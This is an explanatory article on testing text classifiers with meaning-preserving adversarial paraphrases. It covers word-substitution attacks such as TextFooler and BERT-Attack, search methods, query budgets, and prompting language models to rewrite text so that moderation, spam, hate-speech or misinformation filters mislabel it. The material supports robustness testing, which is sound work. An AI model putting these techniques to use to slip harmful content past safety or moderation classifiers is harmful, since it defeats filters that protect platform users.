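# Testing text classifiers with meaning-preserving adversarial paraphrases

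## What counts as a meaning-preserving attack on a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative review. It can classify a sentence correctly but misclassify a rewording that any reader would take to mean the same thing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classification, correctly labels the review negative. When "film" is changed to "films", the same classifier labels it positive, although the review is just as negative as before.

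Researchers call such a rewording an adversarial example and the classifier under test the victim classifier. Automated searches for adversarial examples can measure robustness, which is how well a classifier's correct answers stay correct when someone rewords the input.

### Labels, scores and the people who want to change them

A text classifier usually derives its label from a score. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) uses s(x) for this score, which represents how likely the text x is to belong to the category of interest. The classifier returns the label 1 if s(x) exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

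OpenAI runs a public classifier of this sort for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. In a sample output in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. Scores may shift as OpenAI upgrades the model, according to the guide, so a robustness figure for such a service applies only to the version tested.

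Large platforms use classifiers to filter posts, sometimes before human review and sometimes without it. Mail services use them to filter spam. Credibility classifiers try to identify propaganda, rumors, articles from hyperpartisan outlets and claims that the available evidence refutes. In all of these uses, someone may want the classifier to be wrong. An author whose post has been blocked, for example, can reword it and try again. Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct labels on a set of test texts, does not measure how well a classifier handles such attempts, because most writers of the test texts were not trying to get past it.

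Przybyła and colleagues give an example from their experiments. A small neural network correctly labeled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings until it replaced "Despite" with "Given". The network then labeled the sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty, which corresponds to a propaganda score of about 0.45, just under the threshold.

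### The definition in symbols

Write x for the original text, y for its correct label and f for the victim classifier, so that f(x) is the label the classifier returns. Write x′ for a variant, which is any altered version of x, good or bad. A constraint C is a test that compares x with x′ and either passes or fails the variant. With constraints C₁ to Cₙ, the variant x′ is an adversarial example if four conditions hold:

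1. f(x) = y. The classifier gets the original right.
2. f(x′) ≠ y. The classifier gives the variant a different label.
3. Cᵢ(x, x′) holds for every i from 1 to n. The variant passes all the constraints.
4. The correct label of x′ is still y.

The first condition excludes texts that the classifier already mislabels, because a changed answer on one of those may be a correction. The second and third conditions follow Morris and colleagues in separating the goal of an attack from the constraints on it. TextAttack, a Python library of ready-made attacks, uses the same division.

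The fourth condition is needed because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a text can keep its meaning while its correct label changes. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. It is easier to change the meaning and keep the label. For example, a review that praises the acting and a variant that praises the music are both positive, but they do not mean the same thing.

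The propaganda sentence above is a harder case. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" turns the left's alleged hysteria from an obstacle to the conclusion into a reason for it. The loaded phrase that makes the sentence propaganda is still there, so the label plausibly still applies. Przybyła and colleagues count the result as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning, but a strict judge of paraphrase would reject it.

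Without the fourth condition, a test can count a classifier's correct prediction as an error. One attack that Morris and colleagues examined changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, as most readers' judgment probably would.

Researchers use "valid" in more than one way. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) uses it for an adversarial example that preserves the class label of the original. A stricter sense is more useful for testing with paraphrases. In this sense, a valid variant is a usable text that keeps the original's meaning and correct label. An adversarial example is then a valid variant that the victim classifier gets wrong even though it got the original right.

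### Four kinds of constraint

The idea of an adversarial example spread from work on images, where the constraints are simpler. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Text is made of discrete units, so any change to a word such as "film" produces a different string of letters, and a reader who compares the two versions will see it. Discreteness also makes attacks harder to compute. An attacker can calculate in which direction to shift the numbers that represent a word inside the classifier, but a small step in that direction usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word.

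Attacks on text therefore need a substitute for invisibility. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides them by the substitute they use. Some are designed to produce text that looks almost the same as the original, for instance by writing "ca||" for "call". Others, including paraphrases, are designed to produce text that means the same.

Morris and colleagues sort the possible constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

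A semantic constraint requires the variant to keep the meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" violates it.

Under a grammatical constraint, an attack may not introduce grammatical errors, such as "compares" in "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" The meaning is still clear, but someone trying to get a plagiarized essay past a plagiarism checker could not hand in prose like that.

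An overlap constraint limits how much an attack may change the wording or spelling of a text. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Spelling "summer's" as "5umm3r's" and garbling "compare" takes many such edits. Overlap is a poor guide to meaning, though. Changing "summer" to "winter" takes only four replacements in a 39-character line, while a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its original. Paraphrase attacks generally drop this constraint.

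The last kind of constraint, non-suspicion, requires that the text not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare will suspect tampering. Whether a text meets this constraint depends on the reader and the occasion. A sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) argue in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that suspiciousness is also a matter of degree. In their example, a review begins "graced with the kind of social texture". Changing "graced" to "gaced" could pass for a human typo, but changing the opening to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike" is much more suspicious.

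### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A program can count character edits exactly. It has no such direct way to decide whether two sentences mean the same, so most attacks use a stand-in. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length, the text's embedding. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

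cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose an encoder gives an original text the embedding a = (2, 1, 2) and two variants the embeddings b = (2, 2, 1) and c = (1, 2, −2). Each has length 3, since its squared entries add up to 9. For the first variant, a · b = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the second, a · c = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is 0. A constraint with a minimum similarity of 0.8 accepts the first variant and rejects the second. Doubling every entry of b would not change the cosine, because the numerator and the denominator would both double.

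The formula does not determine where the threshold should lie. Morris and colleagues set theirs by asking people whether the meaning had survived. Przybyła and colleagues doubt that any fixed minimum can guarantee that the label still applies, and they ask how many words one can replace in a genuine news story before it stops being credible. Cosine similarity can also be high when the meaning is reversed. Adding "not" to a sentence leaves nearly all its words in place, and an encoder may change the embedding only slightly. The score is useful for discarding bad variants with little computation, but it is much weaker evidence that a variant is good.

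### What the tester decides beforehand

Two tests of the same classifier can give very different results if the testers allow different attacks. Testers need to settle and record four choices before they run the first variant through the classifier.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker can see of the victim classifier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. An attack is black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit texts and look at the output. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In practice, it matters a good deal whether a black-box attacker sees the classifier's scores or only its labels.

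| Access | What the attack sees | How it can use this |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the model's weights | Calculate which words matter most to the decision |
| Black-box with scores | The label and the score | Try an edit and see how far the score moves |
| Black-box with labels only | The label | See only whether an edit has changed the decision |

Scores can be used to measure whether a change brings the text closer to a different label. In the propaganda case, a reworded sentence that scored 0.70 would still carry the old label, but the score would suggest that similar changes are worth trying. Labels alone don't provide that information, so many label-only attacks start from a heavily altered text that already changes the label and work back toward the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, study this setting on the ground that most real services do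 not provide scores. OpenAI's moderation service does, so the tester has to look up what the particular service returns. Developers who test their own classifier can choose any level of access. White-box attacks suit a worst-case test, and black-box ones come closer to what an outsider can do.

A query is one text submitted to the victim classifier, and the query budget is the number of queries allowed per original. Queries cost money, and a stream of near-identical texts may expose the attacker. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) mostly allow 50 attempts. They base their limit on social media, where estimates of how many posts a user may submit range from 10 to 100 a day. Guo and colleagues vary the budget with the length of the text, from 50 queries for the shortest reviews (about 20 words)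 to 1,000 for long ones (about 215 words). They count every query, including those used to find a starting point.

Their results show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on its query budget. TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that uses the classifier's scores, changed BERT's label on 13.69% of the short film reviews it attacked with 50 queries per review, 51.87% with 100, and 73.24% with 150. Any of these figures would be misleading if a tester reported it without the query budget.

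A small query budget can also make a classifier seem safer than it is. Przybyła and colleagues set no limit in their 2023 benchmark and only recorded the number of queries, partly because an attacker who knows the training data can build a substitute classifier and practice on it as often as they like. The attacker then sends only the finished text to the real system.

The tester also chooses the goal of the attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. For a classifier that sorts news into four topics, an untargeted attack can produce any of the three wrong topics, while a targeted attack might have to produce sport. With two categories there is only one wrong label, so the two goals coincide for any single text, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural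 Language Processing*. The tester must still choose which originals to attack. If the threat is somebody trying to get past a content filter, the relevant originals are the harmful texts that the filter currently catches, because that person has no use for a harmless post that the filter now blocks.

Finally, the tester should choose constraints that suit the setting. A phishing email has to pass the spam filter and then convince its recipient, so it needs to look natural as well as keep its message. Fake reviews are similar. An insult that gets past a filter for offensive language only has to remain offensive, and its readers may not mind that it looks altered. Tonni and colleagues cite this case, from Chen and colleagues, to argue that not every attack needs to be imperceptible. Looser constraints let more variants through and raise the success rate, so two attacks are comparable only under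 the same constraints.

A generator, which may be a word-substitution program or a language model, writes variants of each original text. The tester discards outputs that aren't rewrites, such as refusals and garbled or empty texts, then checks separately whether each remaining variant keeps the meaning and whether the original's correct label still applies. Many attacks query the victim classifier during generation, but a changed prediction counts only if the variant passes every check. Finally, the tester counts the originals with at least one variant that passes every check and changes the prediction.

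## Producing variants by replacing words and searching

Most automated attacks published by 2020 replace words one at a time and query the victim classifier to see which replacements help. A text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 variants, because each word can stay as it is or take any of its substitutes (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word film review with ten substitutes per word has about 7 × 10²⁰ variants. An attack can submit only a tiny fraction of these, so it needs a rule for choosing them.

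### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library of that name, breaks every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal function determines whether a variant has succeeded. It also scores unsuccessful variants so that the attack can build on the most promising ones. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, the score is typically 1 minus the classifier's probability for the correct label. The transformation takes a text and returns a list of altered versions, such as every version in which a thesaurus synonym replaces one word. The constraints then filter out low-quality versions. The search method determines which of the remaining versions to submit to the classifier and which to alter further.

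Each named attack, which the library calls a recipe, combines one choice of each part. The recipes below all have the untargeted goal and don't change stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".

| Recipe | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby words in an embedding space | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
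| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | Share of words changed, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| Alzantot | Nearby words in an embedding space | Share of words changed, word similarity, fit with the context | Genetic algorithm |
| PSO | Words that share a unit of meaning in the HowNet database | None beyond the ban on stop words | Particle swarm |
| HotFlip | Words chosen from the classifier's gradients (white-box) | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |

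A tester can change one part of an attack and keep the others, for example by running TextFooler's substitutions and constraints with a beam search. Results can differ even when the same attack is rerun. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler through their library against BERT classifiers, it succeeded on all 100 of the long film reviews they tried, compared with 85.0% in the original experiments. On news items, its success rate was 79.5%, down from 86.7%.

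### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which is designed for a black-box attacker who sees the classifier's scores. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the decision and replaces them, most important first, until the label changes.

To measure the importance of a word w, TextFooler deletes it and queries the classifier again. Write F_y(x) for the score that the classifier gives to the label y, and x∖w for the text without w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is the fall in the score of the correct label:

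I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)

If the deletion alone changes the label from y to some other label z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of z:

I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_z(x∖w) − F_z(x)]

The second formula moves such words up the ranking. TextFooler then removes stop words from the list, mainly to avoid wrecking the grammar.

TextFooler next looks for substitutes for the most important remaining word. It compares words using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, much as a sentence embedding represents a whole text. Its embeddings are "counter-fitted", meaning they were adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms better than ordinary embeddings do. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. It drops candidates with a different part of speech, puts each of the others into the sentence, and drops those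 that lower the sentence similarity too far.

TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the version with the lowest score for the correct label, if that score is lower than the current text's, and goes on to the next word. The search is greedy, meaning that TextFooler never revisits a replacement it has made.

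Take the review "This charming film never drags", and suppose that a classifier gives it a score of 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word in turn gives these results:

| Word deleted | Score for positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| This | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| charming | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| never | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| drags | 0.80 | 0.10 |

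Without "never", the review becomes "This charming film drags", and the label changes to negative. The importance of "never" is therefore (0.90 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.10) = 1.20. But "never" and "this" are stop words, which leaves "charming", "drags" and "film", in that order. So far the attack has made six queries, one for the original and five for the deletions.

Suppose three substitutes for "charming" pass the constraints: "delightful" (0.92), "cute" (0.74) and "quaint" (0.58). The part-of-speech check has already removed the noun "charmer" without using a query. None of the three changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "quaint", the lowest-scoring substitute, and moves on to "drags". The substitutes that pass for this word are "lags" (0.55), "drag" (0.46) and "pulls" (0.41). The last two change the label. "Pulls" has the lower score, but "drag" makes the sentence more similar to the original,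 so the attack returns "This quaint film never drag". It has used 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 queries.

The result has a grammatical error, while the grammatical variant "This quaint film never lags" did not fool the classifier. TextFooler's part-of-speech check could not catch the error because "drag" and "drags" are both verbs.

TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler uses different settings from the original paper. It sets the minimum similarity between words to 0.5 because, according to a comment in the recipe, the paper's value of 0.7 does not match the code released with it. The sentence similarity threshold differs because of a bug in that code. The code was supposed to convert the angle between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1, which requires dividing the angle by π, but it left out the division. As a result, a threshold of 0.5 allowed angles of only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees,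 which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. With the division, the same threshold would have accepted angles of up to 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0. TextAttack's recipe reproduces the stricter behavior of the original code.

Two more settings loosen the sentence similarity check. The recipe compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so a text can drift a little further from the original at every step. It also skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words, so only the checks on individual words would apply to the five-word review above.

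TextFooler was very successful against the BERT classifiers of 2019. It reduced accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. That figure is now of historical interest, both because the classifier is old and because the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points when researchers later tightened the constraints to preserve meaning and grammar.

### Replacements from a masked language model

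TextFooler looks up a word's neighbors without regard to the sentence around it, so "show" has the same neighbors whether a cinema shows a film or a kidnapper shows the ransom money. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets its candidates from BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. BERT's suggestions therefore depend on the context.

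BERT-Attack ranks words in almost the same way as TextFooler. It replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and measures how far the classifier's raw score for the correct label falls. It then runs the original text through BERT once, with no words hidden, and takes the K most probable words at every position as candidates. Because the original word is part of BERT's input, the candidates tend to stay closer to its meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might well suggest "dog".

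BERT-Attack submits the candidates for a word one at a time and stops at the first that changes the label, whereas TextFooler submits all the remaining candidates before it chooses. This probably explains part of why BERT-Attack needed fewer queries on long film reviews, an average of 454 compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. BERT's accuracy fell to similar levels, 11.4% under BERT-Attack and 13.6% under TextFooler.

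BERT splits rare words into pieces, so BERT-Attack has to assemble substitutes for them from pieces. With K candidates for each of t pieces, there are K^t combinations, which the attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns them. TextAttack's version sets K to 48, so a word of three pieces has 110,592 combinations. The documentation for this version calls the attack "super slow" and recommends a smaller K.

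Antonyms are a more serious problem. A masked language model does not distinguish them from synonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" fit into the same sentences. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to filter out antonyms for sentiment classification, but not for other tasks. The library's recipe lists no antonym filter among its constraints, and it accepts any variant with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 to the original. Running it on product reviews will probably produce some variants that praise what the original criticized.

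Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) developed *BAE*, a related attack that does hide part of the text before using BERT to predict words, and that can insert words as well as replace them. They developed it because rule-based synonym replacement often produces words that don't fit the context and that people easily spot.

### Greedy, beam and genetic search

TextFooler and BERT-Attack fix in advance the order in which they replace words, whereas a plain greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word in each round, keeps the single best variant and starts the next round from it. Suppose "film" in the example also has three acceptable substitutes. The first round then takes nine queries. If no single replacement changes the label, the second round takes six more for the two remaining words. Including the query for the original, the total is 16, compared with 12 for TextFooler.

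Beam search works in the same way but keeps the best b variants after each round, where b is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1. With a width of 2, the second round extends two variants and takes up to 12 queries, for a total of up to 22. The wider beam can still find a successful variant when the replacement that looked best in the first round doesn't lead to one.

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of variants. The implementation that Yoo and colleagues tested starts with 60, each made by replacing one randomly chosen word with its most damaging substitute. In every generation, the algorithm keeps the best variant unchanged. To fill the other 59 places, it picks pairs of parents, favoring those that mislead the classifier most, mixes the words of each pair into a child, and replaces one more word in the child. It stops when the best variant changes the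 label, or after 20 generations.

Particle swarm optimization also uses a population of 60 and at most 20 rounds. It mixes each variant with the best version of that variant and the best variant in the whole population found so far.

### The search-method benchmark

Early researchers who proposed a new search method often also changed the substitutes or the constraints, which made it hard to tell which search was best. Yoo and colleagues avoided this by running each search method in the same three search spaces, each consisting of all the variants that a given transformation and set of constraints allow.

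The first space takes substitutes from counter-fitted word embeddings. The second takes them from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, and the third from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms. All three require a matching part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9 between the original text and the variant, although the measure of similarity varies. The attacks targeted BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, both trained on business reviews from Yelp and on short film reviews. They also targeted BERT on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

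These are the results for BERT on the Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack. In the second column, b is the beam width, p is the population size and g is the number of generations.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion (as in TextFooler) | W × T | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
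| Words in random order | W × T | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy | W² × T | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | b × W² × T | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The search space affected the success rate more than the search method did. With embeddings as the source of substitutes, the success rate ranged from 29.9% to 47.2% across search methods. With ranking by deletion as the search method, it ranged from 33.7% to 91.9% across sources of substitutes. HowNet's high success rates do not show that it is a better source of valid variants, because Yoo and colleagues did not apply the word similarity constraint to its substitutes and measured the quality of the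 variants only with automatic scores.

Within a given search space, more queries generally bring more successes, but the returns diminish quickly. Particle swarm optimization used on average 6.3 times as many queries as the wide beam search (excluding one extreme case), but its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm needed more queries than the wide beam search in 11 of 15 combinations of classifier, task and search space, but had a higher success rate in only one.

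Beam search also changed the fewest words. On the Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, its successful variants differed from the originals in 3.2% of their words, compared with 6.9% for ranking by deletion. A variant with fewer changes is more likely to be valid, so a search that takes less computation may look worse once someone checks whether its variants are valid.

The benchmark seems to contradict the original TextFooler experiments on how much it helps to rank words by importance. When Jin and colleagues replaced their ranking with a random choice of words, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews under attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Yoo and colleagues found almost no difference on short film reviews with embedding substitutes, where attacks succeeded on 17.6% with a random order and 17.0% with ranking by deletion. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues let the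 random attack change only as many words as the ranked one, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue until it had tried every word. Ranking helps an attack succeed with few changes, and in a large search space it can also raise the success rate, as the HowNet column shows.

The preferred method also depends on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues varied the limit from 0 to 20,000 queries per text for Yelp reviews and from 0 to 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, attacks that rank the words first did well with small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. With the very smallest budgets, a random order beat ranking by deletion, because the ranking uses one query per word before the attack tries any substitutes. On the sentence pairs, which are shorter still, the queries used for ranking brought no benefit.

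They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. For a tester who wants the highest success rate on long texts, however much computation it takes, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization. The success rates come from classifiers that are now old, but the advice still holds because the relative amounts of computation depend mostly on how the searches work. A classifier will also appear more robust when tested only with importance ranking than when tested with beam search in the same search space.

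If an attacker has only 50 attempts, the limit Przybyła and colleagues mostly used, these methods are suitable only for short texts. Ranking by deletion needed 29 to 59 queries per success on the film reviews, depending on the search space, and at least 189 on the Yelp reviews.

### How word replacement fails

Longer texts take more queries because ranking the words requires at least one query per word, and the attack usually has to replace more words. TextFooler made an average of 166 queries against BERT on film reviews of 20 words, 1,134 on reviews of 215 words and 4,403 on news articles of 885 words. An attacker limited to 100 posts a day would need about six weeks for one of these news articles.

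The other weakness is the quality of the paraphrases. Jin and colleagues found that their attack sometimes used the wrong sense of a word, turning "One man shows the ransom money" into "One man testify the ransom money". It also changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. The library's version of TextFooler explicitly allows nouns to replace verbs.

The sentence similarity check removes some bad substitutes. TextFooler changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction" without the check and to "very affective" with it. The second is better, but a reviewer still wouldn't write it.

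In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) counted three kinds of error in 1,800 customer reviews that TextFooler had altered. In 598 reviews, a new word's form did not match the original, such as "technician" for "technical". In 100, the attack had changed a name, as when "from the us and china" became "from the us and porcelain". In 22, a foreign word had replaced an English one, such as "lois", French for "laws", in place of "bill".

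The same study added constraints against all three errors and reran the attack on the 449 reviews whose altered versions human raters had found furthest from the originals. The raters judged 247 of the new versions closer. Some of that improvement may be chance, because the researchers had picked the worst-rated reviews and the raters often disagreed with one another. Still, a rule against changing names is easy to add, and changing a name clearly changes the meaning.

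Word replacement can also remove negations. TextAttack's documentation shows its embedding-based substitution tool, run without the full TextFooler recipe, changing "What I cannot create" to "What I notable create". The TextFooler recipe would not make this change, because its list of stop words includes "cannot", "not" and "never". A tester who assembles an attack from separate parts has to supply such a list. Even then, the attack can only replace words in place and cannot reorder a sentence or split it in two, as a person rewriting the text would.

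### Running these attacks in 2026

TextAttack is still maintained. Version 0.3.11 was released on August 14, 2026, and the recipe list now includes LEAP, which combines WordNet synonyms with a variant of particle swarm optimization. The developers still describe the library as "alpha" and advise against comparing unmodified recipes, because their constraints differ. For example, TextFooler's similarity threshold is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.88, while BERT-Attack's is equivalent to about 0.2.

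As of October 2020, the library provided 82 trained classifiers. They are useful for learning the tools but too old for judging current systems. To test another classifier, the tester writes a short wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns an array of scores. The attacks then run unchanged.

Some recent experiments still use older classifiers. Tonni and colleagues attacked a BERT model they had trained to predict a reviewer's gender. TextFooler fooled it on 3,426 of the 4,095 reviews it had classified correctly, a success rate of 84%. The paper reports an accuracy under attack of 8.8%, but its counts imply about 13.4% on the 5,000-review test set. BERT remains easy to fool under TextFooler's loose constraints whichever figure is right, but the experiment does not show how a newer classifier would perform.

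Testers should record the library version along with the recipe, since bug fixes have affected results. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.2.15 corrected an error that had made reported query counts too low. It also fixed BERT-Attack's substitution component, which had been trying the least probable words first. Version 0.3.7 reduced the number of queries needed for importance ranking when the constraints rule out some words in advance. In the example above, skipping the two stop words during ranking would cut the total from 12 queries to 10.

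## Asking a language model for rewrites

Unlike a word-substitution attack, a language model's rewrite of a whole sentence can change its syntax, the order of its points, and its register (its level of formality and tone). The model can work with no feedback from the victim classifier, or with feedback on every word it writes. More feedback usually makes an attack more successful, but it requires more access to the classifier and more queries.

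### What rewriting adds and what it costs

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) compares synonym substitution with a language model's rewrite on one passage. The study's classifier adds up weighted features of a text and flags the text as machine-written if the sum is positive. Replacing some of the words that raised the sum with synonyms lowered it to 2.94, so the classifier still flagged the passage. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini to make the passage sound more human, it restructured the sentences, and the sum fell to about −0.3. The rewrite was also much shorter, so it may have lost some of the content.

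A change of register can be enough to mislead a classifier. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models on judging whether news articles were real or fake. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. The models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while their confidence stayed high. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B correctly classified 86.9% of the originals and about 49% of the rewrites.

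In a separate comparison, neutral and objective rewrites lowered accuracy only slightly, but sensational and emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Singh and colleagues did not break down the errors by class, so a sensational tone may mostly make true articles look fake, which would not help anyone trying to get a fake article past a filter.

The main drawback of using a language model is that the tester has less control over what changes. With word substitution, the tester can forbid changes to names or negations in advance. A language model may change any part of the text, including its meaning, and the tester can find out only by checking the rewrite.

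*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three hate speech classifiers, including the OpenAI moderation model described earlier. The paraphrase attack generally succeeded less often than the other attacks, but it needed only about 16 queries per text, while most of the others needed more than 100. TextFooler got past the OpenAI model with 99.1% of the texts in one set of 120.

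The paraphrases were also less likely to be valid. Becker and colleagues read ten from their attacks on Perspective, Google's classifier. Five no longer attacked the same group of people, and four were no longer hateful. In the small samples they checked from the other attacks, 70% to 100% of the paraphrases were as hateful as the originals. They used BLOOMZ-3B, a small, old model, to generate the paraphrases, and they suspect that its safety training caused some of the changes. A newer model would write better, but it might also refuse or tone down more of the texts.

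### A single instruction

The simplest method sends the generator one prompt per variant and uses the victim classifier only to check the result. PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, introduced, is an early example. Its prompt has three parts:

- The original input is the text together with its correct label.
- The attack objective asks for a new sentence that has the same meaning but should receive a different label.
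- The attack guidance specifies one way to alter the sentence and asks for the new sentence and nothing else.

The table shows how often each of the nine versions of the guidance made GPT-3.5 misclassify a sentence from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences labeled positive or negative. In the last column, the prompt also included five examples of the requested change.

| Level | Requested change | Instruction only | With examples |
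|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in at most two words | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Character | Change at most two letters | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Character | Add at most two characters at the end | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Word | Replace at most two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Word | Delete at most two words that add no meaning | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Word | Add at most two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless user name at the end | 22.4% | 25.8% |
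| Sentence | Paraphrase the sentence | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Sentence | Change the syntactic structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

Only the last two instructions ask for a real rewrite. When the prompt included examples, they were the most successful instructions on SST-2, but not elsewhere. On the other five test sets, which involve comparing two texts, they succeeded on about 10% to 11% of sentences on average, while changing two letters succeeded on about 16%. Part of their advantage on SST-2 may be that a loose paraphrase can weaken the opinion in a review.

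PromptAttack's best-known result is a 75.2% success rate on SST-2, compared with 33.0% for AdvGLUE, an earlier benchmark of adversarial examples. The attack tried all nine instructions, with examples, on every sentence, and succeeded if any one variant both fooled GPT-3.5 and passed a filter for faithfulness to the original. Without the examples, the rate was 56.0%. The comparison favors PromptAttack because AdvGLUE's texts were written to fool BERT-type classifiers, not GPT-3.5.

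GPT-3.5 was both the generator and the victim classifier in this experiment. When a model attacks itself, the success rate depends on both how well it writes and how easily it makes mistakes. Llama2-7B, for example, often copied the arrow that separated the original from the altered sentence in the examples, and the filter easily rejected such texts. Its success rate against itself on SST-2 was 48.4% with examples and 66.8% without, although the classifier was the same.

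Better-written variants also revealed more errors. Across all six test sets, Llama2-7B misclassified an average of 50.8% of the sentences when it wrote the variants itself, and 64.9% when GPT-3.5 wrote them. A tester comparing two classifiers should therefore use the same generator for both.

PromptAttack was largely ineffective in a later study. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran its strongest version, without the filter, against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. It succeeded on no more than 1.2% of the texts in any of their five test sets, which covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. The 2023 experiments used different tasks, so newer models are not the only possible reason for the drop.

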